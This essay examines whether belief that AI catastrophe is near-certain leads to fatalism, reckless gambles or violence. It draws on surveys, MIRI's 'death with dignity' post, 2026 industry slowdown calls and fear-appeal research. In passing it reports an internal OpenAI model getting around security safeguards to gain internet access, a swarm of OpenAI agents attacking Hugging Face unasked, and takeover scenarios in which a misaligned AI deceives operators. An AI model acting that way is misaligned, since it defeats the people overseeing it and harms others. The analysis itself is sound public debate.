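# Does believing AI doom is near-certain lead to giving up, reckless gambles or violence?

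## What do AI pessimists believe, and what do critics fear will follow?

AI pessimists think that catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence is near-certain unless the present course changes. Most of them expect everyone on Earth to die, killed by a machine that does not exist yet and would outthink the best humans at almost every mental task. Newspapers and opponents often call them "doomers". Their fear reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building the technology sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

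Many critics think the pessimists are wrong. Others argue that even if the pessimists are right, their belief is dangerous to hold and to spread. They fear that people who expect the end of the world may stop trying to prevent it, take reckless chances, or attack those they blame.

### Why some people expect superhuman AI to be fatal

The best-known statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The nonprofit spent years on technical research into controlling superhuman AI and now prioritises policy and public communication. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning. Engineers build a large language model by letting an optimisation procedure adjust billions of numbers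 over trillions of words, and nobody can tell from the resulting numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Training that rewards success also tends to produce systems with goals, in the limited sense that a chess program behaves as though it wants to win. Engineers cannot choose those goals precisely. Evolution favoured bodies that survive and reproduce, and the result was people who crave ice cream. Training for helpfulness could similarly produce a machine with aims its makers never intended and little reason to keep humans alive. If that machine also thought thousands of times faster than people and could copy itself in minutes, Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would have no chance of winning a conflict with it.

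Kraus calls the case vivid but unproven. Alignment, making an AI system's goals match what people want, may be easier than the comparison with evolution suggests, since evolution had no engineer who could stop it, run tests and make changes. A misaligned machine might also fail to take over if companies guarded their systems well and used other AI systems to watch it. In the meantime, visible accidents could bring regulation, and each generation of AI could help make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from systems too weak to kill anyone may not apply to systems that can, much as tests on Earth do not guarantee that a spacecraft will work near Mars. Their answer depends on a fairly sharp break between the two kinds of system, and Kraus sees no clear reason to expect one.

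### A prediction with an "if" in it

The book's central claim is that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares separately predict that superintelligence will arrive at some point, but they wrote the book in the hope of proving that prediction wrong. They propose a treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

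The overall risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether anyone builds superhuman AI. Leaving aside disasters from lesser systems, it is the chance that someone builds superhuman AI multiplied by the chance that it proves fatal once built. If someone puts the first figure at 50% and the second at 95%, her overall estimate is 47.5%. If a treaty led her to lower the first figure to 10%, her overall estimate would drop to 9.5%, though she would still think superhuman AI just as deadly if built.

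Yudkowsky has sometimes made outright forecasts rather than conditional ones. In a 2022 post announcing a strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he called survival "unattainable", and he once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Somebody who hears only that figure will come away with a much bleaker message than the one in the book's title. Kraus thinks such confidence is premature.

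### How many people share the fear, and how strongly

A figure like Yudkowsky's 99.5% is called a p(doom), a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a percentage makes a claim with no data behind it seem scientific. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, partly agrees. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The numbers are best read as a record of how worried people are.

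The longest series of such estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which drew 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to about 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%.

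So neither near-certainty nor unconcern is typical of the field. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower while the highest reached 100%, and concludes that there is no expert consensus for an outsider to defer to. The researchers' worry did not lead them to agree on what to do, either. Asked which pace of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited to the survey replied, staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented, and the answers are now almost two years old.

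Current and former employees of those companies have since given their own figures. Some come from filmed interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found its subjects through its own contacts. Palisade acknowledges that they are not a representative sample, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Other figures appear in Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* and in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The time frames and assumptions differ so much that averaging the figures makes little sense.

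| Person | Chance of extinction | Time frame | Qualification | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Next decade | Personal view; he calls the risk from today's models low | Financial Express |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported | He considers the figure absurdly high | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None reported | Compares it to a coin toss | SMARTmania |
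| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (as reported) | Three years | Assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

Survey results depend on who is asked as much as on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a version of the AI Impacts question before hearing the speakers. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, but the respondents had chosen to attend an event about the risk, and their version of the question added the word "unimpeded". Surveys also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The threshold was something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which would be terrible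 but far short of extinction.

Many Americans are alarmed about AI. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, in the days after Coxon's resignation. In that poll, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The 17% come closest to the pessimists, though an answer in an online poll is weak evidence of settled conviction. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat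 to human survival, but that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm each other.

### Who is campaigning, and for what

Two protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, often come up in arguments about where the belief leads. Goldman (2026) traces both in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023 to halt what the group calls "dangerous frontier AI". It now has chapters in many places and a separate American organisation led by Holly Elmore. It keeps to lawful protest and lobbying, and explicitly prohibits violence. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, started Stop AI in 2024. Elmore says she threw them out because they wanted illegal civil disobedience. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

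People often confuse a pause with a permanent ban. A pause stops some kinds of development for a set time or until a condition is met, such as researchers showing that a system is safe, while a permanent ban has no end point. MIRI's position lies between the two. It wants an international halt with no set end date, lasting until humanity understands these systems far better. Public opinion is milder. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it.

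### What critics fear

One worry is that people will give up. If disaster looks certain, a researcher may leave the field and a voter may see no point in writing to a representative. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, while resignation is ceasing to act. Exhausted people may stop acting even though they still think effort might help, and fatalists may keep working out of loyalty or habit. The book's thesis does not seem fatalist, since it leaves open whether anyone builds the machine, but the claim that "survival is unattainable" comes much closer to fatalism.

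The second fear is that pessimists will take reckless gambles. When every ordinary plan seems bound to fail, a long shot that might also make matters worse can start to look sensible, because little seems left to lose. AI developers might take such gambles, as well as protesters. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are still "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, people can fear the technology and still hurry to build it, provided they fear a rival's version more.

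Violence draws the most attention, especially since April 2026, when someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told her that people too easily lump those who would destroy technology by force with those who ask for regulation or a pause. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warns that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

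### Three claims that the debate runs together

The claim that belief in doom leads to giving up, reckless gambles or violence can mean at least three things: that the belief logically justifies the act, that the belief makes a person psychologically more likely to do it, or that spreading the belief makes the act more common in a population.

The belief that superhuman AI would kill everyone justifies attacking a laboratory only if the attack would reduce the danger, no less harmful course would work as well, and the attack is morally permissible. Whether these conditions hold has to be settled by argument, because the number of people who carry out attacks can neither establish nor refute them.

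The psychological claim is about how the belief affects people, including people who reason badly, so testing it takes experiments and case histories. Weiss-Blatt is making this kind of claim. She says of Elmore that "she's never advocating violence", so she can accept everything PauseAI says about its principles and still hold that its message pushes some listeners toward extremes. Elmore's reply that her group's stance on violence "has always been incredibly clear" is about what the group endorses, so both of them could be right.

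The effect across a population is harder to work out, because a belief can have opposing effects. It might make a few holders more dangerous while the movement around it gives many others something useful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, defends the group's nonviolent organising for this reason. Tiny effects can also matter. In a poll, 17% of American adults said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which would amount to more than 40 million people. If the belief drove one in ten million of them to violence, there would be about four attackers. That is frightening for the people they target, but an effect this rare is far too small for any laboratory experiment to detect.

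None of the three claims is evidence of whether the pessimists are right about the machines. A shout of "fire" can cause a deadly crush whether or not the theatre is burning. Bad consequences may still be a reason to speak more carefully, and they could change p(doom), the overall estimate. If frightened people gave up or gambled badly, the chance that someone builds a fatal system might rise, and a careful forecaster would have to raise her estimate. If they won a treaty, she would lower it. Neither response would change whether the pessimists are right about what happens once somebody builds the system.

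## If catastrophe is very likely, is effort pointless?

Effort can be worthwhile even if catastrophe is very likely, because its value depends on how much it changes the odds. A patient with a 2% chance of recovery has good reason to take a cheap drug that would raise it to 4%, even though she probably won't recover either way. Someone who gives humanity a 2% chance of surviving advanced AI may feel that nothing she does matters, but she too has reason to act if her work could raise that chance enough.

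### How much a small chance is worth

About eight billion people are alive today, so a project that raises the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point saves about eight million lives in expectation, meaning on average across all possible outcomes. This is true whether the chance rises from 2% to 2.1% or from 50% to 50.1%. If ten thousand people shared the work equally, each would account for about 800 expected lives.

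A high p(doom) is therefore different from fatalism. Someone who puts the risk at 98% still has reason to try if she thinks a treaty would cut it sharply. A person can be a fatalist even at 10%, and so have no reason to try, if she thinks the outcome depends entirely on how hard alignment happens to be and that no research or law will make any difference.

The fatalist is partly right, though. In the comparison above, both projects added a tenth of a point, but such projects may be much harder to find when the situation is desperate. This is easier to see with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 2% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 49. Suppose a good project doubles the odds, which adds one bit to their logarithm, the log-odds. The odds become 2 to 49, and the chance of survival rises to about 3.9%. If the chance started at 50%, the same doubling would raise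 it to about 66.7%, a gain nearly nine times as large.

| Doublings of the odds | Odds of survival | Chance of survival | Points gained by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2.0% | – |
| 1 | 2 to 49 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4 to 49 | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8 to 49 | 14.0% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 16 to 49 | 24.6% | 10.6 |
| 5 | 32 to 49 | 39.5% | 14.9 |
| 6 | 64 to 49 | 56.6% | 17.1 |

If work on AI risk multiplies the odds of survival in this way, a pessimist should expect less from an hour of it than someone who thinks the chances are even, and so has more reason to spend the hour on something else. The same is true of an optimist, because doubling the odds raises a 98% chance of survival only to about 99%. If the chance of survival were exactly zero, doubling the odds would achieve nothing and the fatalist would be right.

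The table also gives a reason to keep going. Six projects that each double the odds would together raise survival from 2% to about 57%, while any five of them would raise it to about 40%. Each project therefore adds about 17 percentage points if the other five go ahead, but less than two if it is the only one. A pessimist who expects many other people to work on the problem should value her own work more than one who expects to work alone.

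Effort doesn't have to multiply the odds, but that is a reasonable model when many things have to go right. If survival takes five independent steps and each has a 46% chance, the overall chance is about 2%, and someone who raises one step to 92% doubles it. Other measures could do much more at once. The treaty in the earlier example raised survival from 52.5% to 90.5%, a gain of a little over three bits.

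### "Death with dignity"

Yudkowsky based an attitude to life on this arithmetic. On 1 April 2022 he published a post calling survival "unattainable" and proposing that people instead help humanity "die with dignity". MIRI had not solved alignment, and he expected other groups' methods to fail too. He thought researchers studying the inner workings of AI systems might at best one day warn a company that its system was possibly planning to deceive its operators, but nobody would know how to build one that wouldn't. He predicted that managers would press on anyway because the warning was uncertain and rivals were close behind. They would also use fatalism to justify continuing, reasoning that if the gloomy prophecies were true, there was nothing anyone could do.

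He did not expect persuasion to be enough, either. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

Yudkowsky thought people would struggle to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", rounded to the nearest percent. So he suggested a goal they could reach. He defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival, so anything that makes survival more likely adds dignity. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, even if everyone dies in the end.

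The phrase sounds like advice to accept death, and Yudkowsky anticipated that reading. When an imagined questioner asks whether dignity means not fighting a hopeless battle, he answers, "Don't be ridiculous. How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?"

Yudkowsky's main worry about simply hoping was self-deception. Faced with terrible odds, people are tempted to pick a plan that works only if some convenient assumption is true, reasoning that if it is false they are dead anyway. He argued that hardly anyone does this just once. They meet another unpleasant fact, assume that away too, and lose track of how many times they have done it. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a situation with less than a 1% chance of being real.

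He did allow that his picture of AI might be wrong in some helpful way that nobody could foresee, and he thought the people best placed to use such a surprise would be those who had kept sight of how bad things were. He rejected comforting lies to the public because people who had been deceiving everyone could hardly expect trust when a real chance appeared. The post also warns against unethical plans conceived in desperation.

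Yudkowsky's behavior fit the arithmetic fairly well. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed closer to 50%, where a given effort changes the odds most, and had burned himself out to some degree. He was now taking some time partly off and "trying a little less hard". This is a mild case of what the critics fear, though exhaustion seems to have contributed as well as pessimism.

The date led many readers to wonder how much of this he meant. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, answered in a comment that he had first cleared with Yudkowsky and Soares. He said the title was a joke, because it presented "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He said the ending was also a joke, where an imagined questioner asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke and Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" Bensinger took the rest as an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views, apart from loose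 expressions such as "0%".

Bensinger wrote that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to share either the forecast or the attitude. Not all of them shared the forecast. In a survey he ran a year earlier, five MIRI researchers estimated the danger at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The sample is very small, but three of the five put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at roughly one in three.

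Bensinger's clarification was much less visible than the post. One newcomer, who had found the post through a web search, suspected that most people who followed a link to it would read only the title or the summary. The summary contains the word "unattainable" but not the definition of dignity or the instruction to keep fighting. A reader who stops there could easily take from it a fatalist message that Yudkowsky rejected later in the post.

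### Replies to the post

The top comment on the post objected that, on an emotional level, the goal was "tantamount to giving up". The commenter doubted that he would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future he wanted to live in, and feared that Yudkowsky's framing would push people towards "ineffective doomerism". This objection is about motivation, so someone could accept Yudkowsky's forecast and all of his arithmetic and still share it.

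Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found the phrase demotivating too. It made him think of terminally ill patients who accept death peacefully. His alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will probably lose if she only tries to limit the damage, so she works out which cards could still win her the game, her "outs", and plays as though she will draw one, even though she knows she probably won't. Ladish thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy with a better name, one that emphasises playing rather than dying. He also wanted to keep hope, which he considered compatible with facing grim probabilities.

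Commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out a weakness in the analogy. A card player knows what is in her deck, while nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. Someone who plays to the few outs she can think of may ruin others she never noticed. Ladish agreed that real outs are hard to find, and said he thought anyone without one should start by looking. But he was more worried about people who never try to find a good plan. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation.

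Not everybody reacted that way. One reader wrote that Yudkowsky's post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because it showed that the experts could not be relied on to save the world. The same message can therefore discourage one person and motivate another. We can't tell from the comments which reaction is more common, because people who comment on a long post about AI risk are an unusual group, and those who quietly gave up would have had little reason to comment.

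*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short restatement of Yudkowsky's framing, is its clearest defence. It describes a person who cares about human survival but thinks nothing she can do has a decent chance of securing it. She may become depressed, or spend her salary on short-term pleasures, when she should be doing whatever has the best chance. To avoid this, she could change her psychology so that long odds no longer discourage her, which would be ideal but is very hard. She could also change her beliefs by persuading herself that something will probably work, or change her goal to raising the log-odds of survival.

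On this account, the new goal is safer than the new belief. Beliefs are connected, so a false belief about the chances of success will distort her predictions about AI and then her decisions. The new goal ranks outcomes in the same order as the old one, because a higher chance of survival always means higher log-odds, but it lets her count a small improvement as an achievement.

That answers the charge that Yudkowsky told people to stop, but his words may still have that effect. "Dying with dignity" already had an ordinary meaning, which a technical definition halfway down a long post could not replace. One commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post, which would keep the reasoning but change the mood. If that is right, much of the disagreement is about tone, and the same forecast could be presented in a more encouraging way. Bensinger advised people to try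 different attitudes and keep whichever works for them.

### What MIRI did next

MIRI kept working on the problem. In December 2020, well before the post, Soares had announced that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and it spent the next two years looking for better plans. It changed course in 2023, and in a strategy update at the start of 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why policy and communication now came ahead of research. The main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not go that far, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

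This came about because MIRI's leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about politics. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium had been the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking those present for their p(doom). Bourgon wrote that MIRI had not expected any of this interest at the start of the year.

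He remained gloomy. He wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". He was comparing plans by how much they changed the odds, which a fatalist would have no reason to do.

The change of strategy had critics too. One commenter expected MIRI to win little political influence while discouraging people from technical work that might have helped. This worry has some merit, because even if an organisation keeps working hard on one route to safety, telling everyone that another is nearly hopeless may lead people suited to that other route to give up. At least one MIRI staff member also disagreed with the change, arguing that research was what the organisation did best.

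Yudkowsky and Soares went on to write their 2025 book, and MIRI staff drafted an international agreement of the kind the book proposes. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a commenter who appeared to speak for the organisation described the book and its publicity as something MIRI had never tried before. In 2014, before he took charge of MIRI, Soares reportedly gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, and more than a decade later he was still campaigning. His case and Yudkowsky's show that people can be nearly certain of catastrophe and keep working to prevent it. The two cases are little evidence of how common this is, because people who lose heart tend to leave organisations like MIRI.

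### Can the course change?

Fatalism is also a claim about the world, and events in 2026 tested part of it. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that frightened people do not suddenly become more reasonable. Four years later, some of the people he had in mind became frightened and asked for limits on their own industry.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. They argued that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow down together.

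On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thought that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

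The companies also slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

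The same day, Amodei asked Congress to require every developer to wait longer, 60 to 90 days, and to let the government halt development of models that are too dangerous. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control.

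Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalled people who saw building AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that they were wrong because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. AI pessimists can agree with that, but they disagree with him about whether any choice that includes building superhuman AI soon could make the risk small.

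A pessimist can measure evidence such as these calls on the same scale as effort, by how much it changes the odds of survival. Suppose she thinks such calls are twice as likely in a world that will bring AI under control as in one that won't. Hearing them should then double her odds of survival, raising the probability from 2% to about 3.9%. She can treat the news as important and still expect the worst. If she thinks executives would make the same speeches in either world, hearing them should not change her estimate at all.

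There are reasons to suspect that they might. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and smaller competitors can't. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days before the November announcement, and that outsiders could not check the delay because only the company knew the original date. Its author believes Anthropic did delay something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule.

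Government had also done little by then. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, summed up the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but models kept getting more powerful. The Business Times reported that prospects for legislation had improved because Democrats had won sweeping midterm victories and public concern was growing.

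So the calls are evidence against one kind of fatalism, the belief that developers will never change course. A costly delay, even a short one, is better evidence than an essay that they will change course. It is less clear that campaigners deserve the credit. Amodei's stated reasons were the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, both of which would have happened without any protests. But he also used the employees' phrase and linked to their statement, so organised pressure from inside the companies may have had some effect.

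The calls do not prove that the change will be large enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the second essay but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls even the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

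Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build it first, and he thinks that safe AI is possible and would bring great benefits. Whether a pause is undesirable depends on how dangerous AI is, while its feasibility depends partly on what companies and governments expect of each other. If they all expect their rivals to carry on, each has a reason to carry on too, so the prediction that nobody will stop is partly self-fulfilling.

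## Do people give up when they are told that disaster is coming?

People who hear that the odds are terrible may lose heart, even if effort can still be worthwhile, as the log-odds argument holds. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, and found that on average they make people somewhat more likely to do what the messages recommend. But a health warning comes with a recommendation, such as getting vaccinated, whereas a warning about AI often leaves the listener with nothing obvious to do.

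### How fear can lead to action or avoidance

The best-known theory of how people respond to warnings is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It describes two judgements that a person makes when she hears one.

She first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems trivial or remote, she loses interest and stops there. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid, and the fear gives her a reason to consider whether the remedy would work, which psychologists call response efficacy, and whether she could carry it out, which they call self-efficacy.

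Her response depends on that second judgement. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of warnings about alcohol, calls the two possible responses danger control and fear control. If she thinks she has a remedy that works and that she can use, she controls the danger by using it. If not, she is still frightened, so she tries to control the fear instead. She may avoid the subject, decide that the warning is exaggerated, or get angry with the person who gave it.

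Warnings about AI can easily fail at the second judgement. Suppose a campaigner tells a woman that AI may kill her children and asks her to write to her representative. She knows she can write a letter, so her self-efficacy is high, but she doubts that a letter could slow a race between giant companies. The model predicts that she will control her fear, perhaps by deciding that the idea is science fiction.

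This woman does nothing because she has stopped believing the warning, whereas critics of AI pessimism usually picture someone who believes it and sees no way out. If the model is right, a hopeless message may lead people to reject pessimism more often than it makes them passive pessimists.

### Fear appeals in experiments

A fear appeal is a message that uses fear to promote a course of action. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues pooled experiments on 248 samples, with 27,372 people in all. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a fear appeal with those of a comparison group. On average, fear appeals moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. This is a modest effect, which put the average person who saw a fear appeal further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

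Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested whether a frightening message backfires, making people less likely to act, if it offers no reassurance about the remedy. The evidence supported only the weaker claim that such a message works less well than one with reassurance, and they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found no support for an older theory that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones because they make people stop paying attention.

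Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined what kind of reassurance helps. They pooled 158 comparisons, counting only effects on intentions and behaviour, and sorted the messages by what they told people about the remedy.

| What the message said about the remedy | Comparisons | People | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
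| It works | 81 | 10,254 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 8,171 | 0.18 |
| It may not work | 17 | 1,311 | 0.23 |

Telling people the remedy works roughly doubled the effect. Telling them they could carry it out made no detectable difference. That result fits poorly with Witte's model, which treats both beliefs as necessary. Messages that described the remedy as hard to carry out had an average effect of only 0.09, but that estimate comes from just 575 people, and the true effect could have been zero.

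If the same holds for AI, campaigners gain little by telling people how easy it is to email a senator, and more by explaining why the email might matter. Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers the treaty as a remedy, while the statement that survival is "unattainable" offers none. The book should therefore move more people to act, even though its forecast of what superhuman AI would do is hardly more optimistic.

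Even doubtful messages had a positive effect, as the last row of the table shows, but this offers little reassurance about predictions of near-certain doom. One of those messages warned that people can catch HIV even if they use a condom, and someone who hears that still has good reason to use one. No message in the table is nearly as discouraging as hearing that everyone will almost certainly die whatever anybody does.

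The effect of a warning also depends on its subject. About 80% of the messages were about health, where people can often protect themselves. Warnings about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, while those about the environment or society had an effect of 0.06, based on 11 comparisons. AI extinction belongs with the second group, because people can't protect themselves from it individually.

Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier synthesis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok that counted only behaviour and found no significant overall effect across eight comparisons. Strong warnings did better there when people had both kinds of efficacy. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart did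 not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages are better at persuading people to do something once than to keep doing it. A frightening speech about AI may therefore be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them as volunteers for five years.

### A doom message in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than cancer is, because in both cases one person's effort makes almost no difference to the outcome. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A comparison group read a passage of literature.

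The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they offered participants a dull task that involved searching for particular combinations of numbers. For each page a participant completed, up to eight, the researchers paid to have a real tree planted.

The doom message increased sharing more than any other message, by 12.1%. People could share a fact about one remedy, eating less meat and dairy, so frightened people were more willing to promote something that others could do. But the doom message also appeared to reduce tree planting, and it lowered support for climate policies among people who had started out sceptical or unsure.

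The tree result gives critics of doom talk less evidence of helplessness than it seems to, because three other approaches also appeared to reduce tree planting: an appeal to work together, an exercise that made climate change feel closer, and a letter to a member of a future generation. The letter, which asked people to describe what they were doing about climate change, was not a message of despair, and it raised support for climate policies more than anything else in the experiment.

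Vlasceanu and colleagues point out that the approaches with this effect also took the longest. Participants may have had less patience left for a tedious task. Some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for time, so time may not explain everything. They also mention learned helplessness, the sense that nothing one does makes any difference, as a possible explanation.

In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to forecast these effects in the United States. For tree planting, neither group's forecasts were more accurate than simple rules such as assuming no effect. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions about how doom talk will change people's behaviour, in either direction.

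The climate results may not carry over to AI. Someone worried about the climate can eat less meat, insulate her house or pay for tree planting. Each of these does a little good even if nobody else joins in, and gives her a way to act on her fear. Someone worried about AI can write to a politician, join a protest, donate money or change career, but most of these achieve something only if many other people do the same. Predictions of doom might therefore discourage people more when they are about AI.

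The average participant rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100, and the doom message lowered policy support only among those who rated theirs below about 65. Fewer people are that sure that AI could kill everyone, so a doom message about AI may lower policy support among a larger share of its audience.

But billions of people cause climate change, while only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, so a law or treaty that bound those companies could do a great deal at once. A campaigner who explains this gives her audience better grounds for thinking political action could work, though there is still little each of them can do alone.

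### When the end seems near

Fear appeals last a few minutes, so research on people who have expected the end of the world for years is more relevant to committed pessimists. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 religiously diverse Americans and found that about a third expected the world to end in their lifetime, according to UC Irvine.

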